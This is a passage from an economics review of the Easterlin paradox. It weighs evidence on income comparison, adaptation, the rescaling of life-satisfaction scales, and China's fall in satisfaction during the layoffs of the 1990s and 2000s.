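The Norwegian figure can give a rough lower limit for b. Card and colleagues assume that people who know nothing about others' pay think it is similar to their own. Under that assumption, the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor depends on a − b when nobody has any information, and on a when everyone has full information. Norwegians had partial information both before and after 2001, so for the gap to widen by 21%, b must be at least about 17% of a. The true share could be much higher, since people could already see each other's houses and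 cars before 2001. It could also be lower if the website widened the gap partly by changing how people treated those whose incomes they had looked up.

### Lotteries and positional goods

Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders who live there, while their neighbours without tickets get nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* that most winners exchanged the BMW for cash. Living next door to winners led people to spend more on cars but, as Card and colleagues note, did not make them less happy, which does not fit the comparison model well. This may be because people mind a neighbour's luck less than a neighbour's salary, since luck does not reflect on them.

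In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of a positional good, whose value depends on how it compares with what others have. Cars are a common example, and a house near the best school in town is another. If every family's income doubles, the same families bid for the same houses and only the price goes up, so the money they spend to get ahead of each other brings no overall gain.

People care more about how they compare with others for some things than for others. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at a school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first they earned more than those around them, and in the second they earned twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. About half chose the lower income. Far fewer were willing to accept less holiday time in order to have more than other people.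 The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a country could gain more satisfaction by taking some of its growth as free time instead of income.

### Other people's success as good news

Someone stuck in a two-lane tunnel may be pleased to see the other lane start moving, because it suggests that their own lane will move soon. Albert Hirschman, a development economist, used this analogy in 1973 to explain why people in fast-growing countries sometimes tolerate rising inequality. If people see others' income as a sign of what they can expect to earn themselves, b can be small or even negative.

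In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found this pattern in 1990s Russia, where people were more satisfied when others with similar characteristics earned more. The economy was changing so fast that other people's pay may have been one of the few clues they had to their own future.

Card and colleagues also designed their study to test this possibility. If coworkers' pay were good news, learning about it should have pleased the lowest-paid staff, who had the most room to catch up, but they became less satisfied. Card and colleagues add that low-paid staff may have raised their expectations of future pay and still resented the present difference. Together with the Russian result, this suggests that b varies with how likely people think they are to catch up. Growth might then raise satisfaction while people expect to share in it, and stop raising it once they see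 that they have not.

### Getting used to one's own income

The model can include adaptation if people judge their income against what they are used to. Suppose that standard is their own income three years earlier, and that they eventually adapt fully. Someone whose income jumps once is more satisfied for three years, then returns to her original level. Someone whose income grows by 2% every year is always about 6% above her standard, which adds a constant 0.06 to her satisfaction when a = 1. At 3% growth, the addition is 0.09. Faster growth therefore gives satisfaction a small one-time increase but does not make it keep rising.

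The same model explains why satisfaction follows the business cycle even if it has no long-run trend. In a recession, incomes drop below what people are used to, and in a recovery, incomes catch up. Easterlin suspected that the drop also hurts more than an equal rise helps, and O'Connor cites later studies that support this.

The most famous evidence for adaptation is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Average happiness was 4.00 out of 5 for the winners, 3.82 for the comparison group and 2.96 for the accident victims. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday events, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Brickman and his co-authors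 had predicted this, reasoning that ordinary pleasures seem dull next to a huge win.

Collins recounts in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?* that the psychologist Dan Gilbert misstated a study when he told a lecture audience that lottery winners and paraplegics were equally happy a year after the win or the accident. Gilbert admitted the error ten years later. In the study, the accident victims were more than a point less happy than the winners. The researchers interviewed each person only once and had no measure of happiness from before either event, so the study also could not show that happiness returns to its old level within a year, though people cite it as proof of that.

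Even the similarity between winners and their neighbours is uncertain. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about one point, the winners' true average could be anywhere from 0.4 points below the neighbours' to almost 0.8 points above it. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, nearly half of the winners the researchers approached did not take part. The prizes started at $50,000, so not all of the winners had become rich for life.

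Later lottery research used far larger samples. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading for over a decade. The difference was modest, about 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

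Ordinary income may be easier to get used to than lottery winnings. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch (2010) followed nearly 8,000 Germans from 1984 to 2000. Most of the effect of a rise in income on happiness disappeared within four years, but they found no clear adaptation to a rise in occupational status. These income rises were not random, so the Swedish lottery study is stronger evidence on whether money can have a lasting effect. But a lottery winner also becomes and stays richer than the people around her, so her lasting satisfaction is evidence against complete adaptation, not against strong comparison effects.

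### Whether the effects are large enough

Comparison and adaptation can explain the flat American trend only if they cancel most of the benefit of a near-tripling of output per person. The table shows how much satisfaction would still have risen if incomes had tripled. It assumes that a is 0.7 ladder points per log unit, which is about the gradient between rich and poor countries.

| Share of the income effect cancelled | Where the share comes from | Rise in average satisfaction |
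|---|---|---|
| 0% | No comparison or adaptation | 0.77 |
| 17% | Lower limit from Norway's tax records | 0.64 |
| 50% | Illustration | 0.38 |
| 80% | The worked example, with b = 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 100% | Luttmer's estimate, taken at face value | 0 |

If 80% of the effect were cancelled, the remaining rise would be about as large as the chance difference between two polls, making it very hard to see in the American data. A rise of 0.64 points would be much easier to see. Comparison at the Norwegian minimum is therefore far too weak to flatten the trend, but comparison as strong as Luttmer found would flatten it even without adaptation.

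The cross-country trends suggest a similar share, since Easterlin and O'Connor's main slopes are 71% to 86% smaller than the slope between rich and poor countries. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out that nothing cancels. If rich countries are more satisfied partly for historical reasons, a is smaller than 0.7 and there is less to cancel.

Comparison and adaptation could plausibly produce a flat trend, but nobody has measured them well enough to show that they did. Comparison probably contributes more, since randomised evidence supports it and the best lottery study found little adaptation. Any effect that fades could also be explained by people becoming stricter in how they used the scale. Luttmer argued from his other measures of well-being that this did not explain his result, but most studies of adaptation rely on the survey answer alone.

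### What people adapt to less

Average satisfaction rose in most countries with long data series. If people adapted fully to everything, or judged every part of life only by comparison, no national average could change for long. Comparison and adaptation may therefore explain why growth adds little to satisfaction, but they do not mean that satisfaction is fixed.

Easterlin argued in 2003 that people compare and adapt less with health and family life than with income. People can see a neighbour's new car more easily than a neighbour's back pain or happy marriage, and pain keeps hurting whether or not other people have it too. He also argued that people don't foresee how quickly their material aspirations will rise, so they spend too much time earning money and too little on their health and families.

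On health, the evidence largely supports him. Richard Lucas's *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) used German and British panels that recorded people's satisfaction before and after they became disabled. Satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee's *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008) found more recovery in British data, but only about 30% of the initial loss after a severe disability and 50% after a moderate one.

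People may also adapt fully to changes in family life. In the German panel that Clark, Diener and colleagues studied, satisfaction rose around the time of marriage or the birth of a child, but they could not rule out that it later returned to its earlier level. They also could not rule out a full return after divorce. On this evidence, getting married is no more certain to raise satisfaction permanently than getting richer. This does not show that family life is unimportant, because an average can hide large differences between good and bad marriages.

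Work belongs beside health on Easterlin's list. Besides the finding that men hardly get used to unemployment, a 2004 study of more than 24,000 Germans by Lucas, Clark and others found that people who had lost their jobs did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after they found new ones. Easterlin later concluded that full employment and social safety nets raise national happiness. The panel evidence supports him at least on full employment, because preventing job losses prevents a harm that people do not fully get used to.

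## How people's use of the answer scale shifts over time

Rescaling could also keep a country's average answer flat while its people became more satisfied. People's standards rise in both adaptation and rescaling, but adaptation changes how satisfied they are, while rescaling changes only the number they give.

The most ambitious attempt to measure rescaling comes from Prati and Senik, in the paper that compiled the American ladder series. They estimate that Americans' latent satisfaction could have at least doubled between 1959 and 2008 while their answers hardly changed. This estimate depends almost entirely on how people judge their past satisfaction when they recall it.

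### A scale that shifts or stretches

Prati and Senik describe the number a person gives as

reported = (latent − k) / d

Latent satisfaction is measured in steps of the ladder as people used it in the first survey, so k starts at 0 and d at 1. If the worst and best lives people can imagine both improve by the same amount, the whole scale shifts up and k rises. With k = 2 and d = 1, someone whose latent satisfaction is 8 reports 6. If only the best possible life improves, the scale stretches and d rises. With k = 0 and d = 1.1, the top of the ladder is at 11 on the old scale, and someone whose latent satisfaction is 8 reports 8 / 1.1, or about 7.3.

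Some people notice such changes in themselves. In 2024 Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%. About half saw no change in their idea of the worst possible life, and among the rest, more thought it had got worse than better. These answers fit a scale that stretches at both ends better than one that shifts up as a whole.

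### Rebuilding satisfaction from memories

Surveys record only the reported score, so latent satisfaction, k and d are all unknown. Since 1959, American pollsters had also asked people which step they stood on five years earlier, and Prati and Senik use these answers as extra information. People answer both questions in one interview, presumably with the same scale in mind, so the difference between the two answers should show how much their lives have changed, without the effect of rescaling.

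In 1959, Americans rated their lives at about 6.59 on average. In 1964, they rated their present lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If their memories were accurate, 6.59 on the old scale and 5.92 on the new one describe the same lives, so the scale had either shifted up by 0.67 points or stretched by a factor of 1.11 (6.59 / 5.92).

Poor memory could also explain part of the difference. To measure this, Prati and Senik asked their American panel to rate their lives on the ladder, and two weeks later asked them where they had stood two weeks before. People's use of the scale was unlikely to have changed in that time, so Prati and Senik attributed the gap between the two answers to memory. On average, people remembered a score 0.12 points lower than the one they had given, with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.17. Unpublished data from the psychologist Farid Anvari gave almost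 the same figure for Western countries, but about 0.44 for South Africa.

Since memory understates the past by 0.12, the correction has to raise the remembered score, from 5.92 to 6.04. The past then looks better and the improvement since then looks smaller. The shift becomes 6.59 − 6.04 = 0.55, and the stretch becomes 6.59 / 6.04 = 1.09. Latent satisfaction in 1964 was therefore 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36 if the scale shifted, or 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.43 if it stretched. The general rules are:

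shift: new latent = old latent + (present score − remembered score − 0.12)

stretch: new latent = old latent × present score / (remembered score + 0.12)

Prati and Senik's printed formula for a shifting scale adds the memory term where it should subtract it, which would make bad memory increase the estimated progress. The mistake seems to be confined to the formula. The memory term totals 1.08 points over the whole series, and subtracting it gives a final value of 12.69, almost exactly the 12.68 they report. Adding it gives 14.85.

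They repeat the calculation in five-year periods up to 2004–2008, which makes nine links. If the scale shifted, latent satisfaction roughly doubles, from 6.59 to 12.7. If it stretched, latent satisfaction reaches 17.2, about 2.6 times the starting value, and GDP per person grew by about the same factor. The method is also fairly robust to the survey changes that distort the raw series. A survey that makes everyone answer half a point higher raises the present and remembered scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

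### How errors add up over nine links

A stretch of about 10% every five years compounds to a factor of 2.4 after nine links, and errors compound the same way. The table shows the final value recalculated from Prati and Senik's five-year averages, using different values for the memory bias.

| Memory bias per link | Final value if the scale shifted | Final value if it stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
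| 0.12 (their estimate) | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| 0.36 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.60 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Prati and Senik tried bias values up to 0.6, and satisfaction still rose. The rise disappears only at a bias of 0.8, nearly seven times their estimate.

A single poll can also noticeably change the final values. In the 1998 poll, the present average was 7.10 and the remembered average was 5.70, a gap of 1.40, the largest in the series. But the paper gives that gap as 0.40, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. If 0.40 is correct, the final values drop to about 11.7 and 14.7, though satisfaction would still have risen a great deal.

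The final values are hard to believe if taken literally. They imply that Americans in 2008 would have rated the average American life of 1959 at 1.0 if the scale had shifted, or 2.7 if it had stretched. Prati and Senik call it implausibly extreme to assume either that people never adapt, as they do in their correction, or that people never rescale, as one does when taking the raw scores at face value. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

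### What people remember

People remember being less satisfied than they said they were at the time. In 2001, Easterlin explained this without assuming that their use of the answer scale had changed. He argued that when people are asked about the past, they judge what they had then by what they want now, rather than recalling how they felt.

Suppose a woman's satisfaction depends on how close her income comes to the income she aspires to. At first she earns $40,000 and aspires to $50,000. Five years later she earns $48,000 and aspires to $60,000. She earns 80% of what she aspires to both times, so she is equally satisfied and gives the same answer. But when an interviewer asks how satisfied she was five years ago, she compares her old $40,000 income with her new $60,000 aspiration and concludes that she was less satisfied then. Her answers fit the pattern that Prati and Senik interpret as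 rescaling, although her satisfaction never rose.

Prati and Senik concede that their data cannot separate the two accounts. Their two-week test does not help, because incomes and aspirations change little in two weeks and the error Easterlin described would appear only over years. To check whether memory becomes more biased over longer periods, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both. This result may not apply to satisfaction, because people can remember an old salary but may have to work out how satisfied they were.

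The memory bias may also depend on how happy people are when surveyed. Prati and Senik's earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much their lives had got worse. Prati and Senik called this "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better" in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*. A constant correction of 0.12 cannot remove an error that varies with current happiness, and in a mostly contented country the error would make people's lives seem to have improved more than they had.

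Another problem is that the population changes between polls. Every pupil in a school grows taller each year, yet the school's average height stays the same because the tallest leave and small children arrive. Likewise, the national average could stay flat even if many adults correctly remembered that their own lives had improved. But this can explain only part of the American gap. A gain of 0.8 points every five years would put 70-year-olds eight points above 20-year-olds, and the ladder barely has room for a difference that large.

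O'Connor replies to Prati and Senik that even the raw scores can show lasting changes in national happiness. He also points out that Easterlin and the psychologist Ed Diener both described satisfaction as a judgment against a standard that each person sets. On that definition, someone who comes to judge the same life more strictly is less satisfied with it, so a rising standard is not a measurement error. Rescaling only makes sense if there is a feeling, separate from the judgment, that can improve while the judgment stays the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "satisfaction" means, which more survey data would not settle.

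### War and the pandemic

Ukraine's average ladder score was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during a full-scale war. In 2023, however, Ukrainians gave their lives of five years earlier an average score of 6.56. Prati and Senik's method implies that latent satisfaction fell by 1.4 points if the scale shrank, or by 2.0 points if it shifted down.

A large fall is much easier to believe than no change, so this is good evidence that raw scores can miss something important. It is weaker evidence for rescaling in particular, because people who had partly got used to the war would also look back on peacetime with lower standards and rate it highly. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since unhappy people tend to exaggerate how much things have got worse, and many Ukrainians left the country between the two polls.

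In Germany, average life satisfaction rose slightly during the pandemic, to 7.69 in 2020. But when Germans looked back in 2022, they rated 2019 at 7.17 and 2020 at 6.58. Prati and Senik conclude that people had lowered their standards during the lockdowns, which hid a fall of about 0.6 points.

Their French data fit this explanation less well. France's statistical office asked about the previous year during the pandemic. In 2020 the French gave the present year and the previous year the same average rating, 6.72. The small fall that Prati and Senik report for France, about 0.1 points, comes entirely from the memory correction, which they had estimated on Americans. A year later the French rated 2020 at 5.96, far below their rating at the time. Linking these answers puts French satisfaction in 2021 about 0.4 points above its 2019 level, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that people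 looking back on 2020 judged it by its lockdowns, much as Easterlin's account would predict.

### Checks against life events

If the corrected scores are closer to latent satisfaction, they should follow events in people's lives more closely than raw scores do. In German panel data from 1985 to 1987, income changes and events such as marriage, job loss and bereavement explained 1.1% of the variation in year-to-year changes in raw scores. For corrected scores, they explained 1.5% if the scale stretched and 2.2% if it shifted. In a British online panel of 990 people, the correction raised the share explained from 2.8% to at least 10%. Changes in the corrected scores were also better at predicting which Germans would marry or have a child in the following year.

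These results show that remembered changes carry information, but they hardly test rescaling. Over one year, the change corrected for a shifting scale is the present score minus the remembered score, minus 0.12. People give both scores in the same interview, where the British respondents also listed the year's events. Two answers given minutes apart should contain less random variation than two given a year apart. If people work out their past satisfaction from what has happened since, as Easterlin thought, the remembered changes would match those events even more closely.

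The most surprising result is that new German parents' raw scores fell by 0.15 points, while their corrected scores rose by 0.20 if the scale stretched and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 if it shifted. The 0.05 becomes 0.16 with no memory correction and −0.05 with twice the correction. The memory correction takes the same amount off everyone's change, so it should not affect how new parents compare with other people. It does here because the regression, as printed, has no constant term, so it compares new parents with zero change rather than with the average change among people who had no child. If most people remember some improvement, almost any event will look better than it was. The result is therefore weak evidence that children make people more satisfied.

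According to Prati and Senik, Caspar Kaiser was the first to propose using people's memories to correct happiness series, in 2022. He used a simpler question that asked only whether people were more satisfied than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. Harrison (2025) reports in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* that most of the effects Kaiser re-estimated stayed the same size. That is reassuring for research on what makes one person more satisfied than another, but not for research on long national trends.

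### Life events as a fixed length

Charlie Harrison, a researcher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, looks for rescaling without using people's memories. If the steps of the satisfaction scale have become wider, losing a job should lower people's answers by fewer steps than it used to, even if it hurts just as much. If each step is 1.5 times as wide (d = 1.5), a latent loss of 0.6 points lowers answers by 0.4 points.

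Harrison applied this idea to about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022, using five events: unemployment, a partner's death, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The effect of unemployment fell from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. The average effect of the five events, weighted by the precision of each estimate, fell by about 35%. If the events matter as much as they used to, the scale has stretched by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. Germany's recent average of about 7.4 would then be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. That is a stretch of about 8% every five years, close to the 10% that Prati and Senik's method gives for the United States.

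A stretched scale should make every effect smaller, but the five events do not all show this pattern. The effect of separation hardly changed. The effect of a partner's death was 17% larger at the end of the period than at the start, although the data are compatible with anything from a 37% fall to a 72% rise.

The events themselves may also have changed. Moving in with a partner, for example, may be a smaller step than it was in 1991. A commenter on Harrison's earlier forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, similarly objected that real happiness may respond differently to the same events in different periods. This objection also applies to the later paper. Harrison tested whether rising incomes had made people less sensitive to events, but the effects shrank just as much when the analysis allowed for income. This result rules out that alternative, but it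 also counts against the usual explanation of rescaling. If higher living standards had stretched the scale, allowing for income should have removed some of the shrinkage.

The method also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale up or down, because such a shift leaves the distances between answers unchanged. If the worst life Germans can imagine had become about four points worse, their true average would still be about 7. Harrison calls the 50% figure highly uncertain, which seems right.

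### Whether averages can be compared at all

Even if people never changed how they use the scale, comparisons across years would still face the objection that averages depend on the assumed distances between answers. Bond and Lang's *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) uses the Easterlin paradox as one of its test cases. The American survey they use offers three answers: "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". To average these, researchers usually assume that latent happiness follows a bell curve with the same spread every year. Bond and Lang's empirical appendix (2018) shows that the spread shrank between 1973 and 2006 as the country grew richer. The direction of the trend then depends on the assumed shape. With a bell curve, average happiness fell slightly as incomes rose. If instead the unhappiest people are much further below the average than the happiest are above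 it, a narrower spread means less extreme misery, which raises the average. If this skew is strong enough, average happiness rises with income. The appendix reverses other well-known findings in the same way. It also shows that different groups did not use the scale alike wherever the data allowed a test of this, provided that latent happiness has one of the shapes the test assumes.

According to Prati and Senik, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) concluded in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that people treat scales with more than three answers as roughly evenly spaced. Similarly, when researchers in an older experiment asked people to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old", the participants divided the lifespan into equal blocks of 15 years.

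This makes extreme skews much less plausible for a scale from 0 to 10. It gives less support to the American happiness trend, because that survey has only three answers. Equal spacing also doesn't rule out rescaling. The steps could have been equal to one another within each year, but wider in 2008 than in 1959.

### If the unit drifts

In the cross-country test of the Easterlin paradox, rescaling would make the slope between growth and satisfaction too low only if people became stricter faster in the countries that grew faster. If people became stricter at the same pace everywhere, every country's satisfaction trend would be too low by a similar amount, and the slope would stay about the same.

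In that case, a little rescaling could explain the paradox. Easterlin and O'Connor's Gallup slope is 0.002 points per year for each percentage point of growth, and a slope of 0.007 would match the gap between rich and poor countries, so rescaling would need to account for the missing 0.005. Prati and Senik's calculation implies that the American scale moved up by about 0.12 points a year while output per person grew by about 2.2% a year, or 0.055 points for each percentage point of growth. Rescaling could therefore explain the paradox even if the true shift was only about a tenth of that size.

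People in rich countries do give higher answers than people in poor ones. If Finns graded their lives against what is possible in Finland and Nigerians against what is possible in Nigeria, the two averages should be much closer than they are. Shifting standards can explain why satisfaction rises less with growth than the differences between countries suggest, but only if people's standards follow changes in their own country's income more closely than differences between countries. That is possible, since people may know more about how their parents lived than about how people live abroad, but nobody has shown it.

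Comparisons made at one time are safer than comparisons across decades. If a city gives free childcare to a random half of its applicants and surveys everyone a year later, any general drift affects both halves equally. The comparison fails only if the childcare itself changes how parents use the scale. Moving to a much richer country may have this kind of effect. Prati and Senik cite a 2015 study of a New Zealand migration lottery in which successful applicants earned far more and placed themselves higher than before they moved, but reported no higher well-being than unsuccessful applicants. The researchers attributed this to rescaling.

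To track a whole country, Prati and Senik recommend that annual surveys also ask people how satisfied they were a year ago and, at least once, two weeks ago, to estimate the memory bias. In *Why you should measure subjective changes*, Kaiser and Prati (2025) propose asking people directly how their satisfaction has changed. They find that the answers respond more to life events, and follow objective benefits more accurately, than differences between scores from separate interviews. With both kinds of question, people may still judge old circumstances by new standards. Both also cover short periods, so measuring a long trend would again require adding up many small remembered changes. Asking older people about their lives twenty or thirty years ago would avoid this, but would rely even more on memory.

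## Social costs that growth figures leave out

Comparison, adaptation and rescaling all involve the standards people use to judge their lives. Growth can also fail to raise satisfaction because something people value gets worse while output rises. GDP includes the extra output but not the loss of job security or trust between neighbours.

China is the largest example. Its real GDP per person grew more than fivefold in the quarter century after 1990, and by 2012 almost every urban household had a washing machine and a refrigerator. Judging by the differences between rich and poor countries, this growth should have raised average life satisfaction by 0.6 to 1 point or more. But Easterlin, Wang and Wang found in *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* that average life satisfaction was lower in 2012 than in 1990.

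### The U-shaped path in China

China's average life satisfaction on the World Values Survey's 1-to-10 scale fell from 7.29 in 1990 to about 6.5 in 2001, then recovered to 6.85 by 2012. Surveys by Gallup and the Chinese company Horizon, which started later in the 1990s, also reached their lowest point between 2000 and 2005. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) uses this U shape to explain why earlier studies disagreed, since those with data ending near the low point found a decline and those with data starting there found a rise.

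Life satisfaction fell most among poorer people. In 1990, 65% of people in the lowest third of incomes rated their satisfaction at 7 or higher, almost the same as the 68% in the highest third. By 2007, the figures were 42% and 71%. A change in how people used the answer scale would not easily explain this, because it would have had to affect the poor far more than the rich.

It is less certain that satisfaction ended up below its 1990 level, because only the World Values Survey goes back that far. Its 1990 sample came mostly from cities. The samples after 1990 also represented the countryside, where later surveys found somewhat lower satisfaction, so some of the fall may come from the change of sample. Easterlin and colleagues point out that the 1990 average was above 7 at every level of education, occupation and income, so no single over-represented group could have produced the high overall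 average. But people may have given uniformly high answers because they were wary of complaining to an interviewer a year after the army killed protesters in Beijing. Brookings' *Why did the Chinese become less happy during their growth boom* adds that no good comparable data exist from before the transition, so it is hard to know whether 1990 was typical.

A team led by the psychologist Cai Huajian reached a more favourable conclusion using surveys up to 2018. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth Raises Happiness in China Since 1990s* (2022), the team found the same U shape, but with an overall rise. The team also combined published studies from 2001 to 2019 and found a steady increase, as expected for a period that starts at the bottom of the U. The two conclusions may both be right, since satisfaction could have been below its 1990 level in 2012 and above it by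 2018.

Cai's team also reports that growth was the "Granger cause" of the increase, meaning that past growth and past happiness together predicted later happiness better than past happiness alone. Something else, such as a recovering job market, could still have driven both growth and happiness.

### The end of the iron rice bowl

In 1990, workers in China's state-owned enterprises had what people called an "iron rice bowl". Their jobs were essentially guaranteed for life and came with subsidised food and housing, health care, childcare and a pension. Many of these enterprises were unprofitable, and in the 1990s the government began to restructure them. In little more than a decade, 50 million of their 78 million workers lost their jobs, and urban collectives laid off another 20 million.

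Employers provided the benefits, so most people who lost their jobs lost their benefits too. Workers who found new jobs in private firms did not get these benefits back, and even those who kept state jobs lost the lifetime guarantee.

Output kept growing because the government concentrated money and skilled managers in a small number of large, productive enterprises. It privatised the small ones, which employed many people but produced little per worker. The policy, whose official slogan was "Grasping the big and letting go of the small", left millions of people without work.

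The effects varied greatly by education and age. Between 2000 and 2005, unemployment reached almost 20% among people with no more than primary schooling, but stayed below 5% among those with a college education. Satisfaction fell most among people born between 1946 and 1960. By 2002 fewer than 70% of them had jobs, and 21% had been forced into early retirement. People who were in their twenties in 1990 ended the period about as satisfied as they began it, and were much more likely to have been to college.

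In 2002, 48% of Chinese respondents told the Pew Research Center that the economy was in a bad state. Only 6% said so in 2014, although the economy was growing considerably faster in 2002. From about 2004 the government slowed the layoffs, and pension and health coverage began to improve. Satisfaction then recovered, including among the poorest third, though that group was still less satisfied in 2012 than in 1990.

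Life satisfaction in the formerly communist countries of Europe followed the same U shape, but output there collapsed along with jobs and welfare provision, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered. In China output rose throughout, which makes the Chinese case unusually good evidence that people can become less satisfied when they lose security, even if the economy is booming.

### Competing explanations for the fall

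Easterlin and colleagues also check whether other possible causes changed direction when satisfaction did.

| Possible cause | While satisfaction fell | While satisfaction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rose sharply | Fell moderately |
| Pension and health coverage | Fell | Rose |
| Trust in other people | Fell at first | Rose towards the end |
| Income inequality | Rose | Rose |
| Coal use, as a sign of pollution | Rose | Rose |
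| Life expectancy | Rose | Rose |

Unemployment and welfare coverage match life satisfaction best, and trust is a borderline case. But the comparison covers only five survey years, and even the correlations for unemployment and coverage fall just short of significance at the loosest threshold in common use. The test also doesn't rule out inequality or pollution as contributing causes. Both could have lowered satisfaction throughout, with the improving job market outweighing their effects after 2005.

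Bartolini and Sarracino (2015), in *The Dark Side of Chinese Growth*, put more emphasis on social capital, meaning the networks, shared norms and trust that help people cooperate. They use a method that divides a change in average satisfaction into two parts. For example, if people who trust others are 0.3 points more satisfied, and the share who trust others falls by 10 percentage points, the method attributes a 0.03-point fall in average satisfaction to declining trust. Any change in how much trust matters for satisfaction goes into a separate "unexplained" part.

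Average satisfaction in the sample fell by 0.71 points between 1990 and 2007. Changes in people's circumstances and attitudes account for about 65% of this fall. Declining social capital accounts for 13.5% of the total fall, greater dissatisfaction with household finances for 15.5%, and rising unemployment for only about 1%.

The last figure covers only the people who were themselves unemployed, so it need not contradict Easterlin. Even a large rise in unemployment has a small direct effect on a national average. If 10% of people lose their jobs and each loses 0.6 points, roughly the effect in Germany in the early 1990s, the average falls by 0.06 points. Most of the damage in China would have to come from fear of losing a job and the loss of benefits, which affected many more people.

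The 15.5% may include some of that damage. Bartolini and Sarracino interpret dissatisfaction with finances as a sign that people were comparing themselves with others, since it rose while incomes were growing. But a worker who has lost free health care and a secure pension has good reason to worry about money even if nobody around him has become richer, and the calculation cannot distinguish that worry from envy.

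### Egypt and Tunisia before 2011

Life ratings also fell while GDP rose in Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings of 2011. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at 7 or higher on the ladder and expect to reach at least 8 in five years. The share of people thriving fell by more than half in Egypt between 2005 and 2010, and it fell sharply in Tunisia between 2008 and 2010.

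A government that tracked only GDP would have missed this. But the category depends partly on what people expect, so the fall may reflect lost hope more than worse living conditions. A few years of data are also weak evidence about long-run trends, and two cases are too few to establish that falling satisfaction leads to revolt.

### When growth goes with rising satisfaction

Comparing many countries can show whether growth tends to go with higher satisfaction under particular conditions. According to O'Connor, Shigehiro Oishi and Selin Kesebir found in 2015 that growth did not raise happiness when income inequality rose. *When Does Economic Growth Improve Life Satisfaction?* (Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow, 2017) also examined trust, using answers from about 224,000 people in 173 national surveys across 46 countries between 1981 and 2012. It measured each country's GDP, inequality and trust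 against that country's own average to separate changes over time from lasting differences between countries.

Outside the formerly communist countries, growth on its own had no significant relationship with satisfaction. In rich countries the relationship depended on inequality, which the study measures with the Gini coefficient. This is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. For the richest countries in the sample, with trust unchanged, the study's coefficients imply roughly:

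effect of one log unit of GDP = 0.03 − 0.10 × change in Gini

Doubling GDP goes with a gain of about 0.2 points in life satisfaction when the Gini coefficient is 2.7 points below the country's average, a typical deviation in the sample, and with a loss of nearly 0.2 points when it is 2.7 points above. In developing countries, growth had no significant relationship with satisfaction whether inequality rose or fell.

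Mikucka and colleagues also conclude that growth does more for satisfaction when trust rises, but the working paper's trust variable seems to be wrong. It is meant to be the share of people in a country who say that most people can be trusted, which averages 33%. The paper lists a standard deviation of 44 percentage points for changes in this share, and its scenario for "increasing trust" is a rise of 90 points. National shares do not change that much. The researchers probably used individual yes-or-no answers by accident, since those do vary that much around a national average. If so, the result mainly shows that trusting people are more satisfied than distrustful people in the same country.

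The better evidence on trust comes from comparing long-run trends. Bartolini and Sarracino report that their 2014 study found no long-run link between growth and satisfaction, but did find a strong correlation between trends in satisfaction and trends in social capital.

None of these studies can show that reducing inequality or building trust would make growth more beneficial. People who are satisfied for other reasons may become more trusting. Mass layoffs can also lower trust, widen inequality and reduce satisfaction, as may have happened in China. To separate these effects, researchers would need something that changed trust or inequality without changing jobs and welfare.

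In *When economic growth improves subjective well-being*, Sarracino, Burger and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend that governments prioritise well-being instead of hoping that the benefits of growth will trickle down. The evidence that growth does not guarantee higher satisfaction supports part of this advice, but it is much less clear which policies would work better.

### Why recessions hurt more than booms help

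Easterlin suspects that a recession hurts more than an equal boom helps. This is an example of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues (2018), whom O'Connor cites in support, found that satisfaction responds more strongly when output shrinks than when it grows. They used European surveys going back to the early 1970s, Gallup data from more than 150 countries and interviews with nearly 2.3 million Americans.

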